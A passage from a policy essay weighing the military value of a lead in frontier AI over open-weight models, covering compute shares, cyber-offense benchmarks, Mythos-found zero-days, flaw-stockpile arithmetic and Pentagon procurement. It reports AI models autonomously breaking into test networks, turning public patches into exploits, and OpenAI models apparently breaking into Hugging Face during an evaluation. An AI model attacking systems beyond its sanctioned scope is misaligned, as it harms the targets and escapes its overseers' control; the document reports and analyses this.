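For a contest task, the odds depend on the gap. The lag is how long a particular capability stays exclusive. An agency that needs three months to break into a network can do so within a six-month lag, if the gap is large enough for it to get in at all. For a threshold task, the gap and the lag may both be irrelevant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. It found that open and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours, but open models reach tasks of eight to twelve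 hours about four months later than closed ones.

### Equal weights, unequal means

Premise 2 of the argument under test was that every rival has the same public models. This does not hold for a state that refuses to run Chinese weights, perhaps for fear of hidden flaws. The best open-weight model it is willing to use is Amazon Ergo, so its baseline is about three months older than its rivals'.

Running the best models also takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, which is more than six Nvidia H100 chips can hold. A unit in the field with one consumer graphics card must use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on such a card match the performance of a given frontier model within a year.

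States differ more in how many copies they can run. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. China's position depends heavily on Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

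Spending plans also favor the United States. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan concluded that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and a race to general AI mattered. China has more spare electricity, having added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this could help it narrow the gap. But extra electricity is of limited use for AI without the chips to use it.

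The value of extra chips depends on the task. In spring 2026, DeepSeek charged $5.22 for V4 Pro to read a million tokens and write another million. At close to that price, a small state can translate its intercepts as well as a large one, and more chips add nothing once all the intercepts are translated. Extra chips matter more in a race to find software flaws. Suppose two states use the same model to look for the same flaw, and every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If one state runs seven copies for every copy its rival runs, it will find the flaw first seven times out of eight. This is the ratio form of the contest function with *m* equal to 1 and computing power as the strength. Seven to one is about the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of computing power. The real advantage would be smaller, because no agency commands its country's whole stock of chips and copies of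 one model tend to get stuck in the same places.

None of this American advantage comes from having a better model, so the United States would keep it even if everyone used the same open-weight model. But Chan doubts that computing power will be decisive. Chinese policy puts more weight on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in machines, where China's manufacturing industry helps. For armed forces that expect to fight with large numbers of cheap drones, factories may matter as much as data centres.

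Skill in running a model also matters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a special prompt from the developer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no particular effort to get the most out of them. A ministry with few engineers will probably get less out of a model than professional evaluators do.

Private data may separate states further. An agency with forty years of a rival's radio traffic, translated by its own linguists, can fine-tune a public model on material that nobody else has. Integration may also separate them, because a model can help direct air defence only if somebody has connected it to the radars and launchers and tested the result, which takes some armed forces far longer than others. There are no public measurements of these differences. They probably favour states with large,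 old intelligence services, and they would persist even if open models matched closed ones.

### What keeps the baseline rising

The baseline rises because companies train strong models and then release the weights. They have become good at training with limited computing power. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, and by Epoch AI's estimates DeepSeek's model took about a seventh as much computation to train, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Chan attributes the efficiency of Chinese models partly to designs that use only some of the weights for each token, and partly to necessity, since American export controls limit the supply of chips.

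Chinese developers also learn directly from frontier models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hide who is behind them. Chan considers distillation a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only so far, and cites the original research that Chinese laboratories publish. Lambert identifies another channel that gets less attention. Leading American developers pay enormous sums for training environments, in which a model practises a task and receives a score, and developers that trail them buy the same environments later at a steep discount.

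Whether to publish a model's weights is a separate decision, and so far publishing has helped Chinese companies commercially. They earn less than American companies from selling access, but free weights have won them users around the world, and Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face. American companies are also releasing more open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights and that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

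The supply of open-weight models could slow for reasons unrelated to publication. In November 2026 the American government and the leading laboratories moved together to block chip smuggling, the rental of chips outside China, and distillation, according to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If the measures work, Chinese developers will have fewer chips and less to copy. Lambert expects open models to struggle as the frontier moves into work such as law, accounting and health care, where training data are more private than computer code. Data for military work are at least as private as data in those fields.

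Developers could also withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba already does this with some of its models, and Epoch AI's records list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. The public lost little in either case, because Qwen3-Max scored slightly below an open-weight model that Alibaba had published two months before, and Moonshot published a better model than Qwen 3.6 Plus within three weeks. Such competition keeps the baseline up when one company withdraws, but it would not if all of them had the same reason to withdraw. Z.ai's market value was $65 billion in July 2026, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Its investors will presumably want much more revenue, and selling access to a model is easier when nobody can download it.

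The Chinese state may also come to have a military reason to stop publication. While American closed models are ahead, a Chinese open-weight release gives the United States nothing it would use in a contest, because it already has a better model. The release may help third countries, but it does little to weaken China's position against its main rival. If a Chinese model took the lead, publishing it would let the United States use the same model that day. A Chinese security establishment that cares about relative advantage should therefore tolerate open release until China takes the lead and then oppose it, which makes the open-weight baseline least secure when it is closest to the frontier.

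If releases did stop, every state would keep the models it had, but those models would fall further behind the frontier. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, the best open-weight model scored about 146 on the Epoch index. If nobody had published a better one since, the gap would have reached 28 points when Claude Fable 5.2 came out fifteen months later. Mozilla put the actual gap at five points on 1 September 2026.

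## Cyber operations as a test of what a lead buys

A state that is months ahead of public models gains from its lead only if it can do something in those months that it could not do later. Cyber operations offer that chance because the software flaws an attacker finds are useful only until they are fixed. These flaws, also called vulnerabilities, are mistakes that let an outsider make a program do what its owner never intended. An attacker who knows of a flaw can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The software's maker can publish a patch, which fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it. A flaw the maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

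Whoever finds a software flaw first decides what happens to it. An intelligence agency can use it to read a foreign ministry's mail for as long as nobody else notices, whereas the software's maker would fix it before the agency could use it. The agency may also lose its access if a third party finds the flaw and reports it, or uses it so clumsily that the ministry investigates. Governments run much of the same software, so an agency that keeps a flaw secret may also leave its own government's ministries open to anyone else who finds it.

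### Kimi K3 against the closed models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how wide the gap was in the summer of 2026. The British and American institutes jointly tested an open-weight model from Moonshot. They published the assessment in July, days before the weights were due to be released, and updated it in August.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Starting from a known flaw, the model must reproduce a crash, then read and change the browser's memory, and finally achieve arbitrary code execution, which means being able to run any code on the target. The most capable American models reached this last stage on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

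Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, because the benchmark gives credit for the earlier stages. That number is a poor guide to its military value, since an attacker who wants to take over a machine needs the last stage. This is what a steep contest looks like in practice: a moderate difference in skill separates a model that often succeeds from one that never does. (With only 41 tasks, "never" is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.)

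The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

An attacker with a weaker model can make up some of this difference by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success, which is about what the best closed models achieve in a single attempt. AISI put the cost of one run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, and at that price ten runs would cost about $460. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize failed attempts for setting off alarms. A security team that shut the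 attacker out after the first failure would leave the weaker model with one try instead of ten. The test may therefore understate the advantage of a better model against an alert opponent.

There are other reasons for caution. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Unlike real networks, the test network contained a route planted for the attacker. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host Kimi K3. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. An intelligence agency that has its own arrangement with the developer might not face those safeguards at all, so the test is about right for comparing the models as such an agency would use them.

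In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular reports that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of them. Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks that involve finding new flaws in real software.

Both sides have advanced since then. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route.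 UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave it a head start and that, again, no security team was watching.

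### What restricted models found first

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview offers some evidence of what a lead produces outside laboratory tests. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, 99% of which were still unfixed. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and another was in a line of code that had passed five million tests. Goldstein also reports in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security* that Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

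Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Defenders therefore had less than five months before an open-weight model that could build complete attacks was available, though it was not quite as good as Mythos.

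The evidence that the NSA has used Mythos to attack is thinner. The Financial Times report mentioned earlier relies on unnamed sources. Two of them said the arrangement would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026), but it is unclear whether Anthropic's engineers help with live operations or only set up the model. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) was published.

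TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and only then explored offensive uses. That order is at least plausible, because the same search for flaws serves defence and attack, and an agency that starts with one has most of what it needs for the other. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives the reported rationale that America's adversaries will use such models too.

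In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. British officials confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography now in use but saw no immediate threat, according to coverage collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Anthropic had published such work as recently as July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Those attacks did not affect any system in use.

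A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher lasts much longer than an ordinary flaw because no small correction can fix it and every user has to move to a different cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. In guidance covered by DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, the NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day. Changing ciphers protects future messages but not the ones a rival has already recorded.

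It is unclear how long one state could keep such a discovery to itself. Two companies separately found weaknesses in this field within a few months of each other. They did not say whether the weaknesses were the same, but they stressed that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### The value of a temporary lead

A simple calculation can show how much the length of the lag matters. Suppose an agency gets an AI model that can find flaws that no public model can. It finds *n* usable flaws at the start of each month and keeps them secret. At the end of each month it loses a fraction *d* of its stock, because makers patch the flaws or other people discover them. After *L* months a public model reaches the same level, and everyone finds and fixes the remaining flaws.

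The agency's haul is then *n* × *L* flaws, minus the losses. But it also matters how long each flaw works, so it helps to count in flaw-months, where one flaw that works for one month is one flaw-month. A flaw found with *k* months left before the public model arrives is worth, on average:

(1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ) / *d*

Let *n* be 10. The table compares lags of four and eight months, which are at or just beyond the two ends of the range of recent estimates for cyber skills.

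| Monthly loss *d* | Lag *L* | Flaws found | Still usable when the lag ends | Flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| None | 8 months | 80 | 80 | 360 |
| 25% | 4 months | 40 | 21 | 78 |
| 25% | 8 months | 80 | 27 | 212 |
| 50% | 4 months | 40 | 9 | 61 |
| 50% | 8 months | 80 | 10 | 140 |

If the agency loses a quarter of its flaws each month, doubling the lag raises its final stock only from 21 flaws to 27, because by then it loses flaws almost as fast as it finds them. But its flaw-months nearly triple. A longer lead is therefore worth much more to an agency that wants to spy continuously than to one saving flaws for a single strike at the start of a war.

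An outsider would most like to know the loss rate. Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, eWeek reports, and the Glasswing partners have their own list of more than 10,000. Anyone who could compare the two lists could roughly estimate how often a rival's model finds flaws that Mythos had already found.

The leader's own side also raises the loss rate. If the NSA is stockpiling flaws that it finds with Mythos, the American companies in Project Glasswing are using the same model to fix some of them, which makes them useless to the NSA. A government can use its lead for attack or defence, but each use weakens the other to some extent.

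A lead need not end on a fixed date either. OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3 had caught up with much of what Mythos Preview could do, and offers it to defenders through a trusted-access programme. If new models keep bringing new flaws within reach, each flaw stays out of followers' reach for the full lag. With ten new flaws a month and 25% lost each month, the agency would hold about 27 at any time with a four-month lag and 36 with an eight-month lag. But to maintain that stock, it has to keep training models or keep buying from someone who does.

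A lead helps defenders only up to a threshold, although attack has no such threshold. If a government's software contains 60 flaws that the new model can find, and its engineers can repair ten a month, they will finish in six months. With a four-month lead, 20 flaws are still open when the rival gets an equally good model. A lead longer than six months gives the defenders no further benefit until the next model arrives.

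In practice, repair rates vary widely. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, completed 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days with the help of Mythos. Power plants and water systems are at the other extreme. Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who points out that operators often haven't updated these systems in years because they fear a change will break something else.

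### The case for being good enough

People who think public models are sufficient have a good case even in cyber operations. Many intrusions need no new discovery, because guessed or stolen passwords still work, and so do ten-year-old flaws on machines that nobody has updated. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside. A state can probably break into a provincial water company's network with a downloaded model. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, found security researchers increasingly worried about cheap, efficient models as well as the best ones.

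Patches also protect everyone who installs them, so a government that uses its AI lead to repair common software shares much of the advantage with other states. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, it protects officials in Beijing as well as in Washington, and a state without a frontier model benefits from the flaws that others find. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy for American cybersecurity, even recommends that general-purpose patches be open source.

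Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it with Firefox. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, although setting up the experiment cost over $100,000. On the most recent versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The result supports the case for sufficiency, because an attacker with a public model can exploit flaws that a better model found if the fixes are slow to reach users.

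Defenders may have an easier job than attackers in one respect, because they have to find and repair flaws but do not have to build complete exploits. Public models caught up first at finding flaws. In June, two outside evaluations put GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A month later, AISI and CAISI found that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could complete a single exploit on their benchmark. An organisation with only public models was therefore better equipped to repair its own software than to break into anyone else's.

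The one much-discussed test of this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and help from open-weight models. METR, which investigated afterwards, describes a break-in. The open-weight models therefore helped to end the attack but did not prevent it, a level of defence that would be good enough for many organisations.

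*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) takes the argument furthest. Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos to everyone in April, because little seemed to have changed a month after GLM-5.3 reached the same level. A run of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert now expects an expensive period of turbulence and admits he is nervous, but he largely stands by his view that it will not be a disaster.

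Lambert may well be right about society at large. But unlike criminals, who reveal themselves in order to get paid, spies try to stay hidden. If an agency had used a lead to read a rival's diplomatic traffic all summer, nothing would have appeared in the news. The absence of a public disaster is therefore weak evidence of how much an intelligence service gained.

Public models are also least adequate against the targets that intelligence services value most, which their owners patch promptly and watch closely. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome using GLM-5.3, without success, though they think better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Being able to break into many water companies does not help an agency that needs to get into a well-defended target this month.

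### Why translation and logistics are different

A lead in cyber operations is valuable because a vulnerability can lose its value once others find it and patch it. By contrast, the intercepts an agency has already translated remain just as useful if a rival agency gets an equally good translator.

In the terms of the model, *n* would be the number of extra intercepts per month that the leading model translates well enough and the public model does not. If the public model is already good enough, *n* is zero and the length of the lag makes no difference. The lead has a limited kind of value where the public model falls short, as it might for a rare language. An eight-month lead then yields twice as many extra translations as a four-month lead. The agency would have regretted waiting for the public model, but when that model catches up, the agency keeps all the extra translations, can carry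 on with the free version, and loses nothing from its rival's improvement.

In logistics, when a model becomes available may matter less than the fielding delay, the time a unit needs to put the model into use. Suppose one state's supply command takes twelve months to field a new model and its rival's takes six. If the first state gets a frontier model today and the rival must wait four months for a public equivalent, the rival's clerks will start using theirs after ten months, two months before the first state's clerks.

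## What governments' rules and purchases reveal

Governments seldom say how much they value an AI lead. But they write rules about which models to buy and which technology to keep from rivals, and they sometimes have to choose between a better model and something else they want. The argument against a halt needs the claim that security establishments value an edge above everything else, and these rules and choices help test that claim.

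### Four standards

Official policy contains at least four standards and does not divide neatly into absolute sufficiency and relative advantage. As before, *q* is the capability of a state's own model, *r* is its rival's, and *t* is the level a task requires. Let *g* be the lead the state wants and *n* the capability of the newest model on the market.

| Standard | Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
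| Good enough for the task | *q* is at least *t* | The task gets harder |
| Fixed lead | *q* is at least *r* + *g*, or at least *g* times *r* | The rival catches up |
| Largest possible lead | *q* − *r* is as large as the state can make it | Any missed chance to widen it |
| Newest model | *q* equals *n* | A new release |

Suppose a state has the newest model, which scores 100, and its rival's model scores 70. The task requires a score of 60, and the state wants a lead of 20. Its model is good enough and up to date, and its lead is big enough. Only a government that wants the largest possible lead would still be dissatisfied. If the rival then reaches 85, the lead shrinks to 15, which is too small, but the model is still good enough for the task. If a company next releases a model that scores 110, the state's model is also out of date until the state installs the new one, even if the rival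 cannot use it.

These governments would react differently to a proposed halt. A government that wants a lead of 20 could accept a cap that preserved that lead, but one that wants the largest possible lead would lose something under any cap on its own training, unless the cap held its rival back at least as much.

### Chips: from two generations to ten to one

American rules on chip exports to China show the standards most clearly, because chips are easier to count than models are to compare. Before 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), American policymakers generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. This approach let China advance as long as the United States advanced too. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it targeted particular companies and withheld only some of the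 newest manufacturing equipment.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this policy. He said the United States would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in a few basic technologies, including the most advanced processors and memory chips. The administration capped the performance of the chips China could buy and lowered the cap over time. Even a fixed cap would have widened the lead, because American chips kept improving. The administration also tightened its restrictions on chipmaking equipment to hold back China's own production. Still, "as possible" leaves room for other considerations, and Sullivan was talking about particular technologies, so his words do not show that the administration would have accepted any sacrifice for a bigger lead.

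The second Trump administration has moved back towards a fixed lead. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, reportedly because the chip was about 18 months behind the best. The H200 should instead be measured against China's own chips. It has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time, and 50% more memory bandwidth. A sale can therefore comply with the 18-month rule and still improve the chips available to China.

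The number of chips China can buy matters as well as their quality. In January 2026 the administration capped Chinese purchases of H200s at half the number sold in the United States. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and the cap allows new H200s to be split at a ratio of 2 to 1, which is far more generous to China. Suppose the American stock is 100 units and the Chinese stock is 10. If American buyers add 40 units of H200s and Chinese buyers add the permitted 20, the ratio drops from 10 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

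John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants a stricter rule. The United States would approve chip exports only while its total computing power in AI data centres was at least ten times China's. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, and would let American firms sell only chips that match what China can already make in quantity.

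In the ratio form of the contest function, with computing power as each side's strength and *m* set to 1, the United States wins 91% of the time at 10 to 1 and 89% at 8 to 1. The difference between these win rates never exceeds about 2.3 percentage points, whatever the value of *m*. If sales under the January rule came to far exceed everything else, the ratio would head toward 2 to 1, where the win rate is 24 points lower than at 10 to 1 when *m* is 1. If computing power works at all like this, a government has a strong military reason to avoid 2 to 1 but hardly any to prefer 10 to 1 over 8 to 1.

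It would also be hard to distinguish a ratio of 10 to 1 from 8 to 1. Moolenaar's threshold lies inside the 9-to-12 range, so it is unclear whether his rule would have permitted sales in April 2026, when the commentary appeared. Epoch AI's figures from November imply a ratio of about 7 to 1, at which the rule would forbid sales. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies produce a yearly estimate, but AI Frontiers points out that they are not set up for this kind of commercial work and that an error would affect a whole year's orders.

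Even so, Moolenaar, a politician known for his hostility to Beijing, has named a ratio that would be enough. Under his rule, China's computing power could grow tenfold if America's did too. This is weak evidence against the idea that people who worry about China always want the largest possible lead. It is weak because the United States already has a lead of roughly ten to one, and because the rule allows sales above that ratio without requiring them. A government could adopt the rule and keep widening the lead by other means.

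### The 30-day rule

The Pentagon has adopted a different standard for the models themselves. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo frames military AI in terms of relative advantage. Hegseth describes it as a race, calls for American "dominance", and wants to build on an existing lead over adversaries. He also wants systems whose parts can be swapped at commercial speed, so that the US maintains "overmatch", a military term for decisive superiority.

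But the instruction about which models to use, headed "AI Model Parity", sets a standard based on how recently a model was released. Hegseth says the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He directs its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion".

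Parity here means parity with the market, because the department's 30 days begin when a company publicly releases a model, regardless of what China has or what soldiers need. If a Chinese model overtook every American one, the department could follow the rule and still be behind. If a new model were no better at logistics forms than the old one, supply clerks would still get it. The rule also gives the department no exclusive edge, since other customers can use a public model as soon as it is released. And the rule seems not to cover a model that its developer releases only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

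The rule makes sense as a shortcut. An official who buys software can't easily find out how good a rival's models are, but can check a release date. If newer models are usually better and the American ones usually lead, staying up to date is an easy way to stay ahead. On this reading, Hegseth wants relative advantage and uses release dates as a proxy for it.

The 30-day rule is an odd proxy under a halt, however, because the Pentagon could meet it indefinitely without further training. If nobody released a better model, the last one would remain the latest. Any objection to a halt would have to come from the rest of the memo.

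The memo also contains traces of absolute sufficiency. Hegseth wants future funding decisions to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. That would favour a widely used old model over an unused new one. He also makes "model objectivity" a primary procurement criterion and demands that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model. Having the newest model is therefore one of several requirements, which the memo does not rank.

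### Fielding delay and the effective lead

Hegseth's emphasis on speed has a sound basis, because slow fielding can use up a lead, as in the example of the two supply commands. The effective lead is the time between one's own forces starting to use a frontier model and the rival's forces starting to use an open-weight model that matches it:

effective lead = model lag + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

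The American delay used to be long. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. If the leader's companies are eight months ahead and the rival takes three months to field a model, an 18-month delay leaves the leader seven months behind in fielding. The one-month delay Hegseth wants would put it ten months ahead.

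In practice the delay has been somewhere between the two. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for its three million staff, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the addition of ChatGPT on 9 February. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a launch date that then slipped. The service opened on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The launch came nearly seven months after the announcement and covered only unclassified work. The Pentagon did not necessarily break the 30-day rule, which counts from a model's release, and later versions may go through faster now that the service has approval.

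The table shows the effective lead in months, with the rival's fielding delay at three months throughout.

| Own fielding delay | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 10 |
| 7 months | 0 | 4 |
| 18 months | −11 | −7 |

Cutting the software approval delay from 18 months to one saves 17 months, about twice an eight-month lag. A defence ministry that wants an effective lead may therefore gain more from hiring people to approve software than from another training run, and it could keep hiring them after a halt.

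The three-month figure for the rival is a guess, since nobody outside the Chinese armed forces knows how fast they field models. If they took a year, the United States would be two months ahead even with its own 18-month delay. The formula can also overstate the leader's lag, because the leader can download the public model too. If it did so in month eight and fielded the model in three months, as its rival is assumed to, both would have it in month 11. But security approval presumably accounts for much of an 18-month delay, and a downloaded model also needs approval.

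A government can also have a model on its network and get little out of it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and reports doing in 20 minutes there what would take four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. One person's estimate proves little, but a twelvefold difference would far exceed most differences between one model and the next.

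### What the Pentagon gave up over Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows roughly how much the department would give up for the best model. Claude was the first frontier model on the department's classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

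Before the break, a senior official told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The official was nonetheless prepared to cut ties, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. "Just behind" is vague, but insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* thought ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close to Claude for warfare. Some officials also thought the United States led China by perhaps 6 to 12 months in using AI for defence, and credited Anthropic with much of that lead.

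On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The department cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude while American forces were using it extensively in the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September. He expected to finish by the end of that month.

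So during a war, the Pentagon was willing to give up what at least some of its own people considered the best model over contract terms. If it had valued the best model above everything else, it would have accepted the two restrictions. The contract price does not measure the value of what it gave up, because the price is what Anthropic charged, not the most the department would have paid.

The Pentagon also gave up less than it seems to have. It replaced Claude with other American frontier models and kept most of its lead over anyone using public ones. Suppose capability was 100 for Claude, 98 for its replacement and 90 for the rival's public model. In a steep contest, with *m* at 20, the switch lowers the chance of winning from 89% to 85%. Dropping to the public model would have lowered it to 50%. Nobody asked the Pentagon to do that, so the dispute provides little evidence about whether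 it would.

The department also softened the loss by moving gradually. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using the company. If the reports about Mythos are right, the NSA, which is part of the same department, kept using an Anthropic model where a lead matters most.

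By September Michael was describing the change as an improvement. He said that soldiers using Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence system, liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong motive to say this. But the rival companies had also had half a year to catch up. If they did, the Pentagon lost a few months' use of a somewhat better model by holding to its position.

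Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on one model, since that model might have fallen behind. He wanted several suppliers because the leader changes every month. A buyer with this view cares a good deal about being near the frontier but much less about which company leads.

Control over a model has military value apart from the model's capability, which makes the dispute harder to interpret. A model that refuses a task is useless for that task, however capable it is, and one that might refuse in the middle of an operation is worse. The appeals court in Washington accepted this argument. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On that view, the Pentagon gave up some capability for reliability and could still have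 been seeking relative advantage.

Politics may explain as much as military judgement does. A federal judge in San Francisco found in August that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael had written to the company that the two sides were "very close". If a few words of contract language separated them, it is hard to believe that anybody had carefully weighed Claude's military value against that difference.

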